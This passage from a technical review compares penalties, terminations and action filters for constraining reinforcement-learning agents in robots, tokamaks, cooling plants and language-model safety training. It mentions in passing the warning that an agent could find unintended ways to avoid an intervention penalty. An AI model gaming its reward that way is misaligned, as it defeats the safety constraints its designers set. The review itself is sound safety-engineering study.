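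Computation was less of a problem than the need for a model. On one graphics processor, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the car and 40 minutes for the drone. Training the task policies took about 4 hours for the car and 13 hours for the drone. The trained policies needed less than a millisecond per decision. When Yun and colleagues added walls on two sides of the drone and retrained it, the filter had nearly three times as many inequalities to handle, but each decision took only about a third longer. All test flights were still safe.

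### Earlier comparisons

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues compared penalties with a filter, the safety layer that learns to predict the constrained quantity one step ahead. In two of their tasks, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a box. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The agent incurred a penalty for coming too close to a wall. The penalty equaled the largest reward in each task, which was 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, in spaces about 1 unit across.

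With every width, a substantial share of the test episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed from task to task, with no clear trend. With the safety layer, no violations occurred on any task with any of the ten seeds, and the agents learned faster. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the safety layer.

The spaceship task may have been especially hard for penalties. The ship earned 1,000 only once, on reaching the target, and the penalty for a single step near a wall cancelled that out. Touching the wall ended the episode and so stopped the penalties, which could have made crashing better than staying near it. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalty zone but not the size of the penalty. Their results also exclude any violations in the random runs used to train the safety layer.

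In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) chose a task in which the best policy operates right at the limits. A simulated seven-joint robot arm has to move all its joints as fast as possible without exceeding limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The fastest allowed motion swings each joint back and forth between its position limits.

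Their hard mechanism is a form of masking. Before each decision, it calculates the range of accelerations that leaves at least one legal option at every later step, and rescales the network's output to that range. They compared it with two penalties. One gradually reduces the reward once a joint passes half of its position or speed limit, and the other sets the reward to zero when a joint exceeds either limit. The table shows the average speed as a fraction of the limit.

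| Method | Speed at 240 decisions per second | Runs with a violation | Speed at 20 decisions per second | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Zero reward on violation | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The masked agent came close to the best possible speed, which was 0.92 at both decision rates. The gradual penalty slowed the arm down because it also discouraged legal motion near the limits. Kiemel and Kröger call the other penalty "hard", but it removes only the reward for the moment of the violation. An agent that gains speed by briefly exceeding a limit can earn the reward again afterwards. The experiment did not test a penalty that was large compared with the reward.

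The masking method also needed much less information than PS2-RL. It uses only the joint limits, which the manufacturer supplies, and the basic relation between acceleration, speed and position. The agent learns everything else without a model, so the extra information the filter uses would be easy to obtain in practice.

### Which action should the agent learn from?

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement, and tested what the agent should learn from when a filter changes its action. In their main task, the agent had to stabilise a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They ran five versions of common learning algorithms with ten seeds each, and all the filters used the same set of safe states.

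The fast cart's agent proposed an acceleration of 0, but the filter executed −2.47. The four options for this case are below, where r is the reward and p is a penalty for triggering the filter.

| What the agent learns from | Recorded acceleration | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its proposal | 0 | r |
| Its proposal, with a penalty | 0 | r − p |
| The executed action | −2.47 | r |
| Both | 0 and −2.47 | r − p and r |

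None of the filtered agents violated the constraint, while the same algorithms without a filter kept violating it even after their performance had levelled off. When the agents learned from their own proposals, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and led to fewer interventions than projection, possibly because random replacements let the agent explore the whole range of safe actions, whereas projection keeps returning it to the edge of that range.

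Learning from the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement usually changes the action more, so the agent learns from an action that its own policy would rarely have chosen. This is a particular problem for PPO. They recommend learning from executed actions only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PS2-RL, for example, uses projection, records the executed actions and trains with SAC, an off-policy algorithm.

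Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection in general, because it has numerical problems and intervenes often. PS2-RL did well with projection, possibly because it includes the correction in its policy updates. Krasowski and colleagues cite earlier claims that policy-gradient methods need this to learn stably, but they say it is unclear whether it matters in practice or whether penalizing interventions is enough.

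### Penalizing interventions

Krasowski and colleagues got the highest reward and the fewest interventions by training on the agent's proposed action with a penalty, and a constant penalty was enough. This held for both projection and replacement. The reward was even higher than the average for the algorithms without a filter.

This penalty breaks the tie that a filter creates. For the cart in (7, 4), accelerating and coasting now have a value of 0.99 − p, while braking still has 0.99. Braking is therefore the best choice for any positive p, even one far too small to deter a violation without the filter. The designer doesn't need to know how large a penalty would ensure safety on its own, and can avoid the problems of very large penalties.

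A penalty for interventions can still be too large. If the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, random exploration will often trigger the filter there, and the agent may learn a slower route. An overly restrictive filter makes this worse, because the agent also loses reward for proposing actions that would have been safe. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that an agent could find unintended ways to avoid the penalty.

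CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a filter with two reward terms. The first penalizes the agent in proportion to how far its proposed action violates the barrier condition. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the difference between the proposed and executed actions grows. In the tests by Yun and colleagues, this combination was always safe, but its tracking was among the worst. The reward terms can teach the agent to propose actions that the filter accepts, but they can't make the filter less restrictive. The results also depend on how Yun and colleagues built the barrier functions, and on their decision to cut off corrections that exceeded the car's or drone's physical limits.

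PS2-RL does not penalize filter interventions. Adding a penalty might make its network safer when the filter is off, but the network would still have no safety guarantee without the filter.

The barrier penalty of Xu and Alrifaee uses a filter's safety condition without running the filter. In their 2026 intersection experiments, they calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected each policy but did not apply the corrections. For the best policy with each type of penalty, the calculated correction was 1.3 per cent with the barrier penalty, 1.9 per cent with the time-to-collision penalty and 10.0 per cent with the distance penalty. The barrier penalty could be useful when many vehicles interact and running the filter at every step takes too much computation, but any actions that the filter would have changed then go uncorrected.

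## Which approach is used on real machines and in language models?

The comparisons in the previous section all ran in simulation. Most of the controllers below also learned in simulation before they ran on real machines, and their designers relied mainly on penalties and on ending the run. But at two cooling plants, the agent learned on the working equipment, and its designers chose a filter. Developers of language models combine both approaches, because software can check some rules about text exactly but cannot check others.

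### Legged robots

In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation for the four-legged robot Solo-12 to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They then ran the policy on the real robot. More than 60 constraints covered joint torques and speeds, foot forces, collisions and the style of the gait.

CaT uses the softer form of termination, which scales down rewards instead of ending the run. At each step, every constraint has a termination probability of

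p_max × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

and the algorithm multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is the highest of these probabilities. Suppose p_max is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half as much as the worst recent violation. The robot then loses 12.5 per cent of its future reward, but it carries on and can learn to recover. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for collisions and foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

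With p_max set to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing. An untrained robot always violates something, so it probably never received any reward. With the mixed settings, the simulated robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time on flat ground, compared with 8 per cent for the paper's version of P3O.

On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 79 per cent of 160 attempts at the obstacles and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A second version, which also treated the commanded walking speed as a constraint, succeeded in 91 per cent but exceeded the limit 1.7 per cent of the time.

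Some machines can't recover from a violation. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps. Each training episode ends if a motor's torque or a wheel's speed exceeds its limit, or if the body hits the ground. So that learning doesn't stall, the designers start with wide limits and tighten them as the policy improves. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) explains that such robots need strict terminations because too much current triggers a protective shutdown and landing too fast can fracture the hardware, and the policy can't learn to recover from either.

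*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaT to the Unitree G1 humanoid. It sets much stricter limits for the arms than for the legs. The termination probability starts to rise at 70 per cent of each limit and reaches 0.375 at 85 per cent of an arm's limit. On the real robot, upper-body accelerations were less than half those of a policy trained with ordinary smoothness rewards. This comparison measures how smoothly the robot moved but doesn't show how often it exceeded a limit.

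In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a CaT-based policy on another humanoid, the Unitree H1, and counted 10.04 violations per second. Adding a control barrier function filter, without retraining the policy, reduced this to 0.80. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations. The H1 figure isn't comparable with Solo-12's 0.5 per cent because the robots and measures differ.

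The filter needs the robot's equations of motion and an estimate of outside forces, such as the ground pushing on a foot. No violations occurred in simulation, where the estimate was nearly perfect. On the real robot, the estimate lags when a foot strikes the ground, which probably explains some of the remaining violations.

Muraccioli and colleagues calculate how far such errors can push a joint past its speed limit. The filter allows a joint to accelerate by at most

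λ × (speed limit − current speed)

where λ is a gain that the designer chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose λ is 50 per second and the real acceleration can exceed the predicted one by 5 radians per second squared. The joint can then exceed its limit by at most 5/50, or 0.1 radians per second, because at that speed the filter demands a deceleration of 5, which cancels the error. This bound applies only while the filter can find an action that satisfies all its constraints.

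### Fusion experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields. If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. This is called a disruption, and it can damage a large machine. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policies then ran on the real device without further training.

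Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated run with a large negative reward when the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. They also used rewards and terminations to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator modeled poorly. A penalty can therefore help a policy transfer to the real machine, provided the designer knows where the simulator is wrong.

The policies held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. In the first experiment, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes (about 0.5 per cent) in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in its outline. But Degrave and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee that disruptions won't occur. They advise a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system for any tokamak that can't tolerate certain kinds of disruption.

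In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues studied the end of an experiment, when operators have to reduce the plasma current without causing a disruption. They fitted a model to data from 311 earlier experiments and used reinforcement learning in that model to design a schedule of commands. The schedule had to keep four quantities linked to disruptions, including plasma density, within limits.

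Wang and colleagues call some of these limits "hard" and others "soft", but enforce both with penalties, which are larger for the hard limits. Each penalty applies only if the estimated probability of a violation exceeds 5 per cent, since avoiding violations in every simulated case would make the schedule too slow.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine experiments. The first reached its target but then ended in a disruption, and they used the next two mainly to fix a software problem. In the fourth, a small error in the gap between the plasma and the wall made the plasma about ten times more unstable, and it disrupted. They then added random gap errors to the training model. The last four experiments all ended successfully, including two that started from a current 20 per cent higher than before. A larger penalty would probably not have prevented the disruption in the fourth experiment,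 because the training model did not then include the gap error that led to it.

Newer work uses similar methods for machines that nobody can experiment on yet. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) trains a controller on a simulated tokamak the size of ITER, which is under construction in France. Software keeps the controller's three commands within their permitted ranges. If the stored energy leaves its permitted range or the simulator fails, the run ends with a reward of −1. An ordinary step earns between 0 and 1 and a run has 400 steps, so a failure after 100 steps loses up to 300 points of future reward before discounting, which is a much stronger deterrent than the explicit penalty. All the test runs lasted to the end, but only in simulation.

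### Learning on a working cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned without an accurate simulator, on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building, both in normal use. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, to use as little energy as possible.

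The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on sensor readings. At each step, it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met all the command constraints, so it could never violate those. Ten neural networks then predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, the agent kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u

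where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2. The agent accepts the action if σ is 0.5 and rejects it if σ is 1. It then usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, with a margin for uncertainty. About 5 per cent of the time it explored, but only among actions that had passed the check.

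Although some small violations were acceptable, Luo and colleagues rejected penalties because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who run the plants. Constraints were also difficult to specify, because plant managers could recognise a violation when they saw one but had never had to list every constraint in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. The agent then handed control back to the plant's existing rule-based controller, as it also did if it violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.

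The agent met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Both violated some limits that turned out to be too tight. The check on sensor readings depends on learned predictions, so it is a filter without a hard guarantee, like the cost critics discussed earlier.

In three-month trials that alternated daily between the two controllers, the agent used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, long-term deployment.

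### Rules about the form of a text

Developers also train language models with model-free methods such as PPO. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The transition adds that token to the end of the text, which always works the same way, whereas the cart's brakes can wear out or behave unexpectedly.

Software can exactly enforce rules about the form of a language model's output by masking every token that would break them. This technique, called constrained decoding, works even with an untrained model and can ensure that the output is a valid data file or one of a fixed list of answers.

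The mask must still account for later tokens. Suppose an output consists only of brackets, may contain at most 10 tokens, and must close every bracket it opens. After 6 tokens, 4 brackets are open. Opening another breaks no rule yet, but it leaves 5 open brackets and only 3 tokens to close them. The mask must therefore block any token that would leave more open brackets than remaining tokens. This is the viability kernel again, with the remaining tokens in place of the distance to the wall, but here the calculation is exact.

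A valid data file can still contain dangerous instructions. No exact test exists for whether a text is harmful, because that depends on its meaning and context. A ban on the word "poison", for example, would block first-aid advice and miss harmful instructions that use other words. If software can't recognise the forbidden states, knowing how the text will change doesn't help.

### Learned costs for harmful answers

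The usual approach is to train a second model to estimate harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. It then treats training the language model as a CMDP, maximizing reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

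*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is safer and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone would show only differences in cost. The labels set the zero point, so that unsafe answers tend to have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, updates it by

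ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

where α is a step size and J_C is the average cost relative to the limit. This keeps λ positive, but a small λ recovers slowly. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 1, one update raises λ by about 10 per cent if it starts at 1, but by only 0.1 per cent if it starts at 0.01. After a long safe period, the penalty may therefore take many updates to respond to new harmful behaviour.

The constraint also limits only the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the very harmful answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this weakness. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. Both still depend on how accurately the cost model scores harm.

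In an early test in *BeaverTails* (2023), the Lagrangian method lowered the cost scores of answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A learned cost model assigned these scores, so the result may reflect that model's mistakes.

### Fixed penalties and safety budgets

Developers still disagree about whether the penalty weight should adjust automatically. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots from images and instructions, uses a Lagrangian method because, with a fixed penalty, the balance between reward and cost is sensitive to the chosen weight.

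A fixed penalty can work well when violations are easy to recognise, as with the destructive commands in Li and Shi's experiments. But software that can recognise such a command well enough to penalise it can usually also block it before it runs.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) shows two ways a self-adjusting weight can fail. The experiments use GRPO, a method without a critic that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. The first failure comes from a biased harm score. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the true harm rate is 3 per cent, but the scorer reports 7 per cent. λ then keeps rising even though the model already meets the limit. If the scorer instead reports too little harm, λ can fall to zero while the model is still over the limit.

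The second problem arises because GRPO standardizes the scores within each group of answers. Suppose four answers are equally helpful and one is harmful, with a cost of 1.

| Weight λ | Scores before rescaling | Scores after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, −10 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Raising λ tenfold does not change what the model learns from these answers. Treating reward and harm separately and applying λ after rescaling fixes this. To correct the bias, the developers label a few hundred answers and use them to calibrate the scorer.

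With both changes, 4.8 per cent of answers on held-out tests were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent under standard GRPO. The rate was lower with every random seed. But the same language model judged the test answers and labelled the calibration data, so any errors it makes could affect both.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

RLHF usually includes another penalty, which discourages the model from changing too much. For an answer y, it is proportional to

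ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The average of this quantity over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets its weight. The penalty helps keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

The drift penalty is a soft constraint on the policy itself, not on the states it reaches, and it doesn't forbid any particular answer. If a harmful answer has a probability of 2 per cent under both models, its penalty is zero. If training raises the probability of a safe refusal from 10 to 90 per cent, the refusal's penalty is β ln 9, or about 2.2β. Developers can calculate the drift exactly from the two models' probabilities, without a learned cost model, but a small drift doesn't mean the answers are safe.

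The drift penalty can even preserve harmful behaviour. With a total score S(y) for each answer, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(S(y)/β)

Suppose harmful answers originally have a probability of 2 per cent and lose 5 points, and all other answers score zero. With β = 1, training can reduce the probability of harm to about 0.014 per cent. With β = 5, training can reduce it only to 0.75 per cent. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, as was also the case under entropy regularisation.

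Developers also handle the two penalties differently. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost has a limit and a self-adjusting weight, while the drift penalty has neither. Half of the drift penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. Because the training objective is divided by 1 + λ, the drift penalty's weight stays the same when λ changes. GRPO normally adds the drift penalty directly to the training loss, as *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. *SafeDojo* sets the drift penalty to zero and relies on GRPO's limit on the size of each update, but keeps the safety constraint.

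### What decided the choice

The choices in these cases depended largely on whether the designers knew the dynamics, whether software could compute the constraint, and whether failures during training would do harm.

| Case | Are the dynamics known? | Can software compute the constraint? | Do training failures do harm? | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robots | Approximately | Yes | No, in simulation | Termination, sometimes with a filter added later |
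| Tokamak control | Approximately | Yes for operating limits, only partly for disruptions | No, in simulation | Termination and penalties |
| Cooling plant commands | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Exact filter |
| Cooling plant sensor readings | Only from plant data | Yes, but future values need a prediction | Yes | Learned filter with a fallback controller |
| Form of a text | Exactly | Yes | Rarely | Token masking |
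| Harm in a text | Exactly | No | Rarely, if nobody acts on the text | Learned cost with a penalty |

Penalties were practical for the robots and tokamaks because failures during training were harmless, but errors in the simulator or model could still cause violations on the real machine. The cooling agent had nowhere harmless to practise, so its designers needed a check before each action, even though they could guarantee only part of it. For language models, the dynamics are the same whether the rule concerns brackets or harm, and the choice between a penalty and a hard constraint depends on whether software can test the rule.
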